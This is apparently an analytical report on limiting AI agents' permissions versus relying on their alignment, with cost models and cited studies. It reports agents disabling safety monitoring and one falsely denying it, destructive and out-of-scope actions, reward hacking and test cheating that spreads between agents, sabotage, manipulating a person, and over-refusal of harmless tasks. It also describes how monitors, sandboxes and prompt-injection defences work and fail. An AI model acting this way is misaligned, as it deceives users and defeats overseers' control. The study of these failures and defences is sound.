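In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One was working on a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team.

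The other agent was moving a program to a new system and disconnected it from the monitor so that the result would match an example it was following. It then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI thinks this could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, though it could have been a mistake. OpenAI is trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable and is developing tests of whether models tend to evade it.

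The repair agent should not have had permission to change the security team's alerts. If those alerts had belonged to an account it could not use, its misreading of the Slack instruction would have been harmless. In the other case, restricting access would not have been enough, because the agent had to edit the program to move it. A fixed check could have blocked any program without a working monitor from launching, or the monitoring could have run outside the program. Every limit depends on the agent being unable to change whatever is checking it, and that condition failed in both incidents.

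### Three actions blocked at Anthropic

Anthropic has published three cases in which auto mode, its automated reviewer, stopped an agent inside the company. None led to harm, but a simpler limit would probably have made the reviewer's judgement unnecessary.

| What Claude was doing | What it tried to do | Simpler limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a report to an internal drive, which failed | Publish the report on a public code-sharing site | No access to public sites for uploads |
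| Working through a long session | Stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips | Permission to stop only its own jobs |
| Setting up read-only access to billing | Use a role with full control of the cloud account | No permission to grant administrator roles |

After each block, Claude found a safer way to continue or asked the user. The failed upload led Claude to a riskier route, much as connection errors did for agents in ToolPrivBench. The billing role was far broader than the request required, like many of the choices in FORTIS.

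Anthropic chose these examples to show a product working, so they aren't evidence of how many similar actions the reviewer allowed. Withholding the permissions these three actions required would have stopped them every time, as long as the agent had no way to obtain those permissions.

### Instructions and good habits

An instruction in a prompt makes some actions less likely but does not limit what an agent can do, as Lemkin found when his agent deleted the database during a freeze. Instructions can also have unintended effects. The person who told OpenAI's agent not to send messages during a search presumably did not expect it to silence security alerts.

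Instructions are still worth writing. In the earlier tests of coding agents, one clear sentence about what each task covered stopped the agents from proposing any out-of-scope actions. The manufacturer should tell its purchasing agent not to edit bank details, since this will prevent some attempts and save the reviewer some work. But when the manufacturer calculates the worst loss the agent could cause, it should assume the agent will ignore the instruction.

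A real limit on access protects better when the model also tends to respect it. Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between two agents that would each handle 1,000 tasks. One tries to use unnecessary access in 2.6% of them, like Claude 4.6 Sonnet on ToolPrivBench, and the other in 33%, like the large model Qwen3.5-397B on the same test. If a reviewer misses 7% of these attempts, about two get through from the first agent and 23 from the second. A human reviewer would also have to judge 26 unnecessary requests from the first agent and 330 from the second, and would probably grow careless with so many. The real rates would differ from those in a benchmark, but the same review would protect the company much better with the more restrained agent.

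A restrained agent is also less likely to find a hole in its limits, and developers can make agents somewhat more restrained. OpenAI reports that, in its evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

A company should be reluctant to loosen a limit because of such a result. Sonnet's scores on ToolPrivBench and FORTIS show how much a model's apparent restraint can depend on the test, and neither test involved an agent that could gain by appearing restrained. If two agents are equally useful, the manufacturer should pick the one that takes less access, but should not give that agent more access than it would have given the other.

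## Harm done through permitted actions

The purchasing agent can harm the manufacturer while using only the access it needs. Suppose the manager asks it to compare three suppliers, and it leaves out the recommended supplier's late deliveries. It has read only files it is allowed to read and written only the report the manager asked for. Limits on its authority restrict which actions it can take, but they don't ensure that its work is good or honest.

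This is a serious objection to using limits in place of alignment, because honest and dishonest work usually require the same actions. The manufacturer could stop the agent from writing misleading reports only by stopping it from writing reports at all. The $5,000 bound on a bad month also fails, since it is valid only if permitted actions are harmless or the company has counted their harm.

### Flawed work through an allowed route

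Much flawed work involves no bad intent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The purchasing agent, for example, might underestimate how many bearings the factory needs next quarter, and the production line would stop even though every order was within the agent's cap.

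A misaligned agent could do such damage on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises case studies from the summer of 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Limiting access rights is a poor defence against code sabotage, because a coding agent must be able to edit code.

It is unclear how often models do this in ordinary use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring about those models, but at least two of them are now more than a year old, and testers can confirm only the sabotage they recognise.

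### Advice to someone with more authority

The purchasing agent can't sign contracts, but the manager can. Suppose the agent recommends a three-year, $900,000 contract that is overpriced by $90,000. If the manager signs it, the company loses that $90,000, even though the agent's own spending limit is $5,000.

Counting that loss raises L to $95,000. With a benefit of $8,000 a month, the share of bad months the company can tolerate falls from 62% to about 8%, almost as low as for an agent with the manager's login. If the manager is sceptical and follows bad advice only one time in five, the expected loss falls to $23,000 and the tolerable share rises to 26%.

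An approval gate offers little protection, because the manager would rely on the agent's own report to decide. The manager could look for other evidence, but they asked the agent to save themselves that effort.

An agent can also use a person to get around a restriction. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. If a sandbox stops an agent from running a program, the agent may only need permission to message someone whose computer has no such sandbox.

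### Small harms repeated many times

Suppose the manufacturer has another agent that checks 200 invoices a day and overlooks a $20 overcharge on one in ten. Nobody would investigate a missing $20, but the mistakes add up to $400 a day, or $100,000 over 250 working days. Many companies use the same few models, so the same error could cost a thousand companies of this size $100 million a year.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 40.7% of the 3,607 unverified reports as involving no real damage, 38.1% as recoverable losses and 3.4% as severe. These reports suggest that most of the misbehaviour people notice is minor. They can't show the total harm from minor misbehaviour, because people don't report problems they haven't noticed, such as an overcharge.

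Repetition makes this kind of harm easier to measure. If one in ten invoices contains a missed overcharge, a clerk who rechecks 50 at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding none. If only one in a thousand does, the clerk will probably find none, but the annual loss is only $1,000. Sampling works as long as the clerk can recognise the error and the agent can't tell which invoices the clerk will check.

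### How often agents cheat

Researchers have measured reward hacking, a kind of dishonest work in which an agent meets the criteria used to grade its work without doing what the user wanted. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

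In a scenario from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share when they compile software. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent needed permission to delete files to do the task. A rule could have prevented the mistake only if the system had a reliable record of which files were in use.

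| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a company's choice of model can matter more than many refinements to the limits it sets.

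Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, and tighter access would prevent some of those cases. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang, a researcher at the security company Cogent, tested this kind of limit by telling five models to cheat. One fixed rule on tool calls reduced successful cheats by about 79%.

Restricting one behaviour can also lead agents to another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, partly because models searched the web for published solutions. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

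Measured rates are probably too low, because a monitor counts only the cheating it detects. UK AISI therefore treats its automated monitor's results as lower bounds. A low rate also doesn't mean the work is good. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but Gray Swan's test, in which the model had the lowest score, could easily miss such a fault.

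### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass the tests or write special code for their inputs, and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Honest and cheating agents used the same tools to read files, write files and submit work, so a list of permitted tools would not have separated them.

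Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In a team, the agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, which software had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw the file, 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Other models differed widely. In a later experiment, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the file held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

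The label seems to have acted partly as permission. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases. But agents also got a method from the cheat, because they could see code that passed a test no correct program could pass.

This second effect makes it hard for a reviewer to stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent result for an approval gate. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file cheated too, almost always after seeing it labelled as rejected. A company should probably remove rejected work from whatever its agents share, although Vaid has not tested whether this helps.

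When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't see and therefore can't write special code for.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they gave warnings, it stayed at 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not.

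The experiments were unusual because honest work could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But agents outside the experiments have worked together on cheating without such help. Faisal reports that in the July breach of Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

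A trial of one agent can therefore badly underestimate p for a team. If the manufacturer runs several purchasing agents with a shared record of past orders, it should test them together, and the test should include an approved order that breaks the rules.

### Systems that only answer questions

A company could respond by taking away all the agent's tools and letting it only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They called such a system an Oracle AI and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

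The main difficulty with limiting an AI system to answering questions is that people act on its answers. A very capable system with aims of its own could choose its answers for their effect on the reader, and might persuade someone to give it more freedom. One precaution is to reset the system after each answer so that it can't build a relationship with the person questioning it. This would interrupt a plan that needs many conversations, but a single misleading answer, for example about a $900,000 contract, could still do harm.

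Eric Drexler was more hopeful in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a collection of services that each perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A service that translates a document or designs a machine part doesn't need long-term goals. Drexler also argued that developers can optimise advice for how well it works without optimising it to persuade, and that separate services can criticise each other's proposals.

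The manufacturer could use one service to extract prices from quotations, another to forecast demand and a third to check the forecast for errors. No single service would then control everything the manager sees. This would make a long, hidden plan harder to carry out and should make bad advice easier to notice.

Giving agents bounded tasks doesn't guarantee honest work, though. Vaid's agents each had one programming problem and at most 20 tool calls, and many still cheated. Services from the same developer may also overlook the same mistakes. Drexler's proposal therefore works best when the critics have a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

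### Work that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs about software come closest to this ideal. A person writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. The agent then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, in a language that ordinary software can check line by line. The checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, whether the error was deliberate or accidental, so the agent's goals are irrelevant.

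Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 per compiled program. People don't need to review the proofs by hand, which would be impossible at that length. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

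A company that accepts such a proof has to trust the specification instead of the agent. The specifications for the 123 libraries came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET, software converted each test into a formal statement, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The result does not show that a library gives the right answers or cover any function that the test never calls. For zlib, a widely used data compression method, Claude proved the stronger claim that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

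Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and its assumptions. They are right, although they have an interest in the claim because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs. An agent that wrote both the specification and the proof could prove something true but useless, so a person has to write or review the specification. This is still far less work than reading 600,000 lines.

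Ordinary software tests are a weaker kind of specification because they cover only some inputs. Vaid's agents cheated by satisfying a faulty test exactly. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at finding cheats afterwards. Efroni instead builds loopholes into tasks and designs them so that software can detect when an agent uses one. A company could use this method to compare agents before choosing one, but it detects only the use of planted loopholes.

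### Work that depends on judgement

Checking an agent's work helps least when experts disagree about what good work looks like. Research planning is a clear example, and it matters because AI companies may want agents to decide which safety research to pursue.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. A model reads each pair and predicts which proposal the researchers preferred.

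The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for other human researchers was 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

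The 77% is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers in a separate discussion, so the two scores in a pair often came from different people. For 50 of the pairs, one other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%. People would agree less on less clear-cut proposals. Before the discussions and the selection of confident answers, the estimated agreement was only 53%. These figures measure agreement between experts, who could all be wrong about which research would succeed.

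*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its tests, 14 models averaged about 51% on two sets of choices between research directions. Averages for engineering choices were 58.1% on one set and 35.9% on another, so these were not reliably easier.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A hurried reviewer who judged AI proposals by how well they read would therefore tend to overrate them.

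An agent could waste a year of a laboratory's work by recommending plausible projects that were unlikely to succeed. It would need no access beyond a text box, and a reviewing model that did no better than chance would not stop it. The agent might do this deliberately, or it might have good intentions and poor judgement.

### What limits and checks can cover

Limits and checks together can replace much of the trust in an agent when the check costs less than the work and doesn't rely on the agent's own account of it. The manufacturer's work varies a great deal in this respect:

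| Kind of work | Useful check | What the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice totals and stock counts | Recalculate or recount | The contract price or the person counting |
| Software with a formal specification | Proof checker | The specification and the checker |
| Software without one | Hidden tests | That the tests cover what matters |
| Frequent, similar decisions | Random samples | That a reviewer can recognise an error |
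| Recommendations and long-term plans | Independent expert opinion | The expert's judgement and often the agent's |

The last kind of work is even harder to check when mistakes take time to appear. If the agent recommends a cheaper bearing that wears out after four years, the company will learn of the mistake long after it has bought thousands of them, and checking the first month's deliveries would not reveal it.

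The company can still limit what it does with advice it can't check. For example, it could forbid the manager to sign any contract above $50,000 unless someone has gathered quotations without the agent's help. If the manager signs at most one smaller contract a month, a 10% overcharge would add no more than $5,000 to the agent's own $5,000 limit. L would be $10,000 instead of $95,000, and the company could tolerate a bad month 44% of the time instead of 8%. But the staff would have to do some of the comparison work on large contracts themselves.

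## What limits cost in productivity

A limit that prevents losses usually prevents or delays some useful work too. In the earlier hypothetical example, keeping the purchasing agent away from the manager's login cut its monthly benefit from $40,000 to $8,000. Real limits have four drawbacks: some tasks become impossible, agents and people spend time waiting, someone has to write and maintain the rules, and the checks use computing power. The first has the best evidence, because researchers can run the same benchmark with and without a limit.

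### Tasks that become impossible

*The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate that allowed payments only to six known account numbers. It blocked a rent payment in an AgentDojo task where the user asks the agent to pay a new landlord. The benchmark's attackers use the same account number as the landlord, so no list of account numbers could have allowed the rent and stopped the attacks. Doing both would have required checking who had asked for the payment.

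In 576 runs of each defence, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks with no defence and 79.7% with the gate, while successful attacks fell from 4.3% to 0.5%. In some of the lost tasks, the gate wrongly blocked payments, and in others the agent failed to recover after a block. A cruder defence that removes whole tools stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of tasks.

Limits block some tasks only when nobody is available to approve an exception. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo cases, each of which paired a user's task with an attack. The limits governed which actions the agent could take and combine in one session. When the software refused everything that needed approval, the agent's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower than without limits. When a simulated person gave the approvals, it was 8.6 points lower. In banking, the agent completed 68.8%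 of tasks without limits, 50.0% with limits and no approvals, and 58.8% with limits and approvals.

Progent, which checks each tool call against rules for the task, reduced productivity much less in its developers' own test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, or about three tasks out of 97. With attackers present, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because a successful attack often distracts an agent from its task.

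Estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL, which makes the agent plan before it reads any outside text, vary widely. CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of harmless tasks without a defence and 30.0% with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar rate with CaMeL, 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 of 97 for Progent. These lower figures may understate CaMeL's performance, because both papers propose rival defences, GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's published code to its own test. The loss in completed tasks is therefore probably larger than the developers' figure suggests, but less than half of all tasks with a good model.

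An agent's productivity can depend more on the policy it works under than on the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same software. One forbade any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, which would stop a purchasing agent from ordering anything after it opened a supplier's email. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under that policy, and 62.5% under one that considered where the data in each action came from. Both were well below the 83.7% it achieved with only AgentDojo's built-in defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL and also found that it completed far fewer tasks with its policies switched on, though it blocked every attack. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

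A company can't estimate its own losses from a benchmark, because they depend on how often its agents need to do something unusual. The manufacturer could replay last year's orders against a proposed set of rules and count how many good ones they would have blocked. This would take an afternoon and be more informative than any of these percentages.

### Why stronger models lose less under CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in productivity from multi-CaMeL, the version for groups of agents, with five models. They used 97 AgentDojo tasks, with the tools divided among several agents, and 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. These runs included no attacks. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

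| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

On the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4.1 lost about two thirds of the work it could otherwise do, while GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL.

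Most failures happened because the model had to write its plan before seeing any data. Suppose the purchasing agent plans to read the price in each supplier's email, but one email says the prices are in an attachment. An ordinary agent would open the attachment, but an agent under CaMeL can do so only if its plan already includes that step. A stronger model probably loses less productivity because its plans include branches for more of these cases.

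Plans also failed when one agent returned data slightly different from what another had requested, such as readings for a nearby date. The requesting agent had written its program in advance, so it sometimes carried on with the wrong data. This failure is worse than a refusal, because the user gets an answer that looks complete.

The pattern has exceptions. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, but lost 20.5 percentage points with it, while GPT-5.5 lost only 8.0. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's security policies, so a company that kept them on would probably complete fewer tasks. Better models should reduce these losses over time, but no model can plan for a step that is impossible to predict.

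### Time spent waiting

An approval gate leaves more tasks possible but makes the agent wait. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, containing 8,761 tool calls, under their reversibility classes and session guard. The agents would have needed approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that agents had completed successfully in the original recordings, only 119 would have needed no approval.

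The simple read/write rule would have interrupted people about as often. Asking only before the most severe actions would have reduced the number of interruptions to 1,087, but that rule caught the fewest harmful actions.

If each request took 15 seconds to answer, the 1,904 requests would take about eight hours of somebody's time. The delay to the agent could be much longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed code changes). If it had stopped for approval at 10:15, it would have waited all night for a decision that took a few seconds.

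A sandbox can remove many of these requests. The one Anthropic announced for Claude Code in October 2025 lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure how much more work people finished.

The closest evidence about output comes from auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer. Anthropic reports that users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it does not describe how it made the comparison. Users who choose auto mode may already be more productive or have work that suits long unattended sessions, and they may split the same work into more pull requests. Vorwerck's report that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions is even weaker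 evidence about output, since removing prompts would lengthen those stretches even if people finished no more work.

No randomised trial seems to have measured how approval prompts affect the amount of work people complete. Anthropic's experiment with testers measured detection, not output. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they made no randomised comparison in real use. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about the mental demands of supervising agents, but their answers can't measure how much the prompts reduced their output. The independent reruns of CaMeL measure performance on benchmark tasks, not people's work. A large company could run such a trial by randomly assigning teams to different settings and comparing their finished work and its defects.

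### When the budget runs out

A budget for irreversible actions reduces productivity only slightly on an ordinary day. In a simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, a company with a $250,000 daily budget could place all its routine orders before a price alert, and half that budget still allowed 93% of them. But when the alert led all 50 agents to buy at once, the full budget allowed only 14% of the extra orders, or about 18 of the roughly 125 implied by the simulation's settings.

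The company might have wanted many of the other orders. If prices rose by 5% before the budget refilled, delaying a $15,000 order would cost $750. Routine orders were also held up after the rush, because the agents had already used up the day's budget. A larger budget would let more orders through, but doubling it pushed losses above the company's $250,000 limit in 33% of runs.

Two changes recovered much of the lost work without raising the ordinary budget. When one workflow misbehaved and used up the shared budget, another could place only 48% of its orders. Capping each workflow at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. In a separate test, an authorised approver could allow up to 50 extra actions per period. This let 93% of orders after the rush go through and added $75,000 of knowingly accepted risk.

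Accurate charges also allow more useful work. When some orders were refundable and others final, charging each order for its likely unrecoverable loss let the company buy 1.8 times as much as it could under a cap on the full price. Charging four times the correct amount let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed to spend. The simulation never returned money to the budget after a refund, so these results probably overstate somewhat how much useful work a budget with accurate charges would block.

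### Writing and maintaining rules

Someone has to decide which actions and combinations of actions to forbid. Muruaga's rules for AgentDojo give a rough idea of how much work this takes. For the office tasks, Muruaga sorted 32 tools into eight kinds of action, and the policy then had to forbid seven pairs of actions and eight longer sequences. The travel tasks had 28 tools but needed only three forbidden pairs and four sequences, so the amount of work depends more on how many outcomes a company wants to prevent than on how many tools it has.

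There are few rules, but omitting one can let many attacks through. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the complete policy blocked every attempt to steal data, but 39.9% of the attempts succeeded after Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair. The company therefore has to recheck the rules whenever it adds a tool, or it may miss a new way to send data out.

CaMeL's planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the format to every tool's description. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which is reasonable for a fixed set of tools but optimistic for a company whose suppliers keep changing their systems.

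Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new ability needs its own configuration. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company with 550 employees, engineers had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and the software still rejected commands that combined several steps. Vorwerck reports that they now use auto mode instead. This saved them work but replaced a fixed list with a model's judgement.

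None of these accounts includes the hours involved. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spent 20 hours writing rules, the rules would cost $2 per task for an agent that handled 1,000 tasks, but $100 per task for one that handled 20. Detailed rules therefore make the most sense for frequent, similar work. For an occasional task, it is probably cheaper to give the agent very little access and have it ask a person about the rest.

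### Computing overhead

Checking fixed rules takes almost no computing time. In Muruaga's test, 99% of checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the model or the network. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger typically took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge. A real ledger would be slower because it would have to save every entry and coordinate between computers. But an agent usually waits far longer for its model to write the next request than it would for the ledger.

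Using a model to review an agent's actions takes extra computing power. Auto mode limits this because most actions need only its quick first stage, and the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's processing. Anthropic describes the extra use as small, and in August 2026 it stopped charging customers on several plans for it.

Strong isolation can also make a product less reliable. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept the virtual machine only for code the agent executes. Customers' security teams also complained that the isolation kept out their monitoring software.

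### When an approval prompt pays for itself

A company can compare the time a prompt takes with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let d be the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, h the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of the prompt. The prompt pays for itself on average when

d × h × L > c.

This example assumes that one command in 10,000 is harmful, that a harmful command costs $50,000, and that a prompt takes 15 seconds of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. Each prompt then costs $0.42, and a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of $5 per command. The table uses detection rates from Anthropic's experiment with testers.

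| Reviewer | Detection rate | Average loss prevented per command |
|---|---|---|
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $0.68 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $4.45 |

Overall, the testers' reviews would be worth slightly more than the $0.42 they cost, but late in a long session they would be worth less than that. They break even at a detection rate of about 8.3%. Auto mode saves the 15 seconds a person would spend on a review, but it sometimes blocks harmless actions. An early version blocked 0.4% of them, so even if each mistake wasted $5 of work, the blocks would add only $0.02 per action.

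The result depends heavily on how long an interruption takes. If the programmer needs two minutes to stop other work, understand the request and resume, the prompt costs $3.33, and the reviewer must catch 67% of harmful commands to justify that cost. If only one command in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful commands prevents $0.45 of loss per command, barely more than a 15-second prompt costs.

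Removing routine prompts leaves requests that are more likely to be harmful, because the agent is asking to do something outside its normal limits. The reviewer may also examine each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, so it can be worth spending much more time on each one. If the purchasing manager spends five minutes checking a new supplier, at $60 an hour, the check costs $5. If one new supplier in 100 is fraudulent and would cost the company $2,500, the check saves more than it costs as long as the manager catches more than one fraud in five.

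Adding a person to an automated reviewer is much harder to justify for routine commands. Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would have raised detection by only about 0.6 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, that is worth about $0.03 per command, far less than the $0.42 each prompt costs. The added human review would be worth the money only if a harmful command cost more than about $730,000, or if people reviewed much more carefully than the testers did. Both may be true of changes to a company's live systems, and Anthropic still recommends that users review such high-stakes changes themselves.

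## Economic pressure to expand autonomy

A limit on an agent costs something every day, while the harm it prevents is rare. In the earlier example, keeping the purchasing agent away from the manager's login costs the manufacturer $32,000 a month in forgone savings. The $500,000 loss that the restriction guards against may not happen for years, and if the restriction works, nobody will see it.

Suppose the agent would misbehave in 10% of months. The manufacturer would then lose an average of $14,000 a month by giving it the login, but gain $6,700 a month by giving it narrow access. Yet a manager who handed over the login would have a 53% chance of going six months without an incident and collecting an extra $192,000, which would make the decision look excellent. If ten competitors took the same risk, about five would go six months without an incident, and the rest of the industry would hear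 mostly about their savings.

Some of the losses also fall on other people. If suppliers and customers would bear half of the $500,000, a company that counted only its own half would accept the login at a p of up to 14% instead of 7%. Developers have a similar incentive. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) points out that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for damage caused by an agent's mistake. A developer earns more when customers let agents do more, but may not have to pay if an agent deletes a customer's database.

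The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation for the company to stay competitive (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Of that group, 91% also wanted more effective controls. The respondents seem to care about risk, since 45% ranked governance and access controls among their highest priorities and only 26% ranked deploying AI as quickly as possible that highly. But companies can speed up approvals immediately, while better controls take time to build.

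### What programmers do with permission prompts

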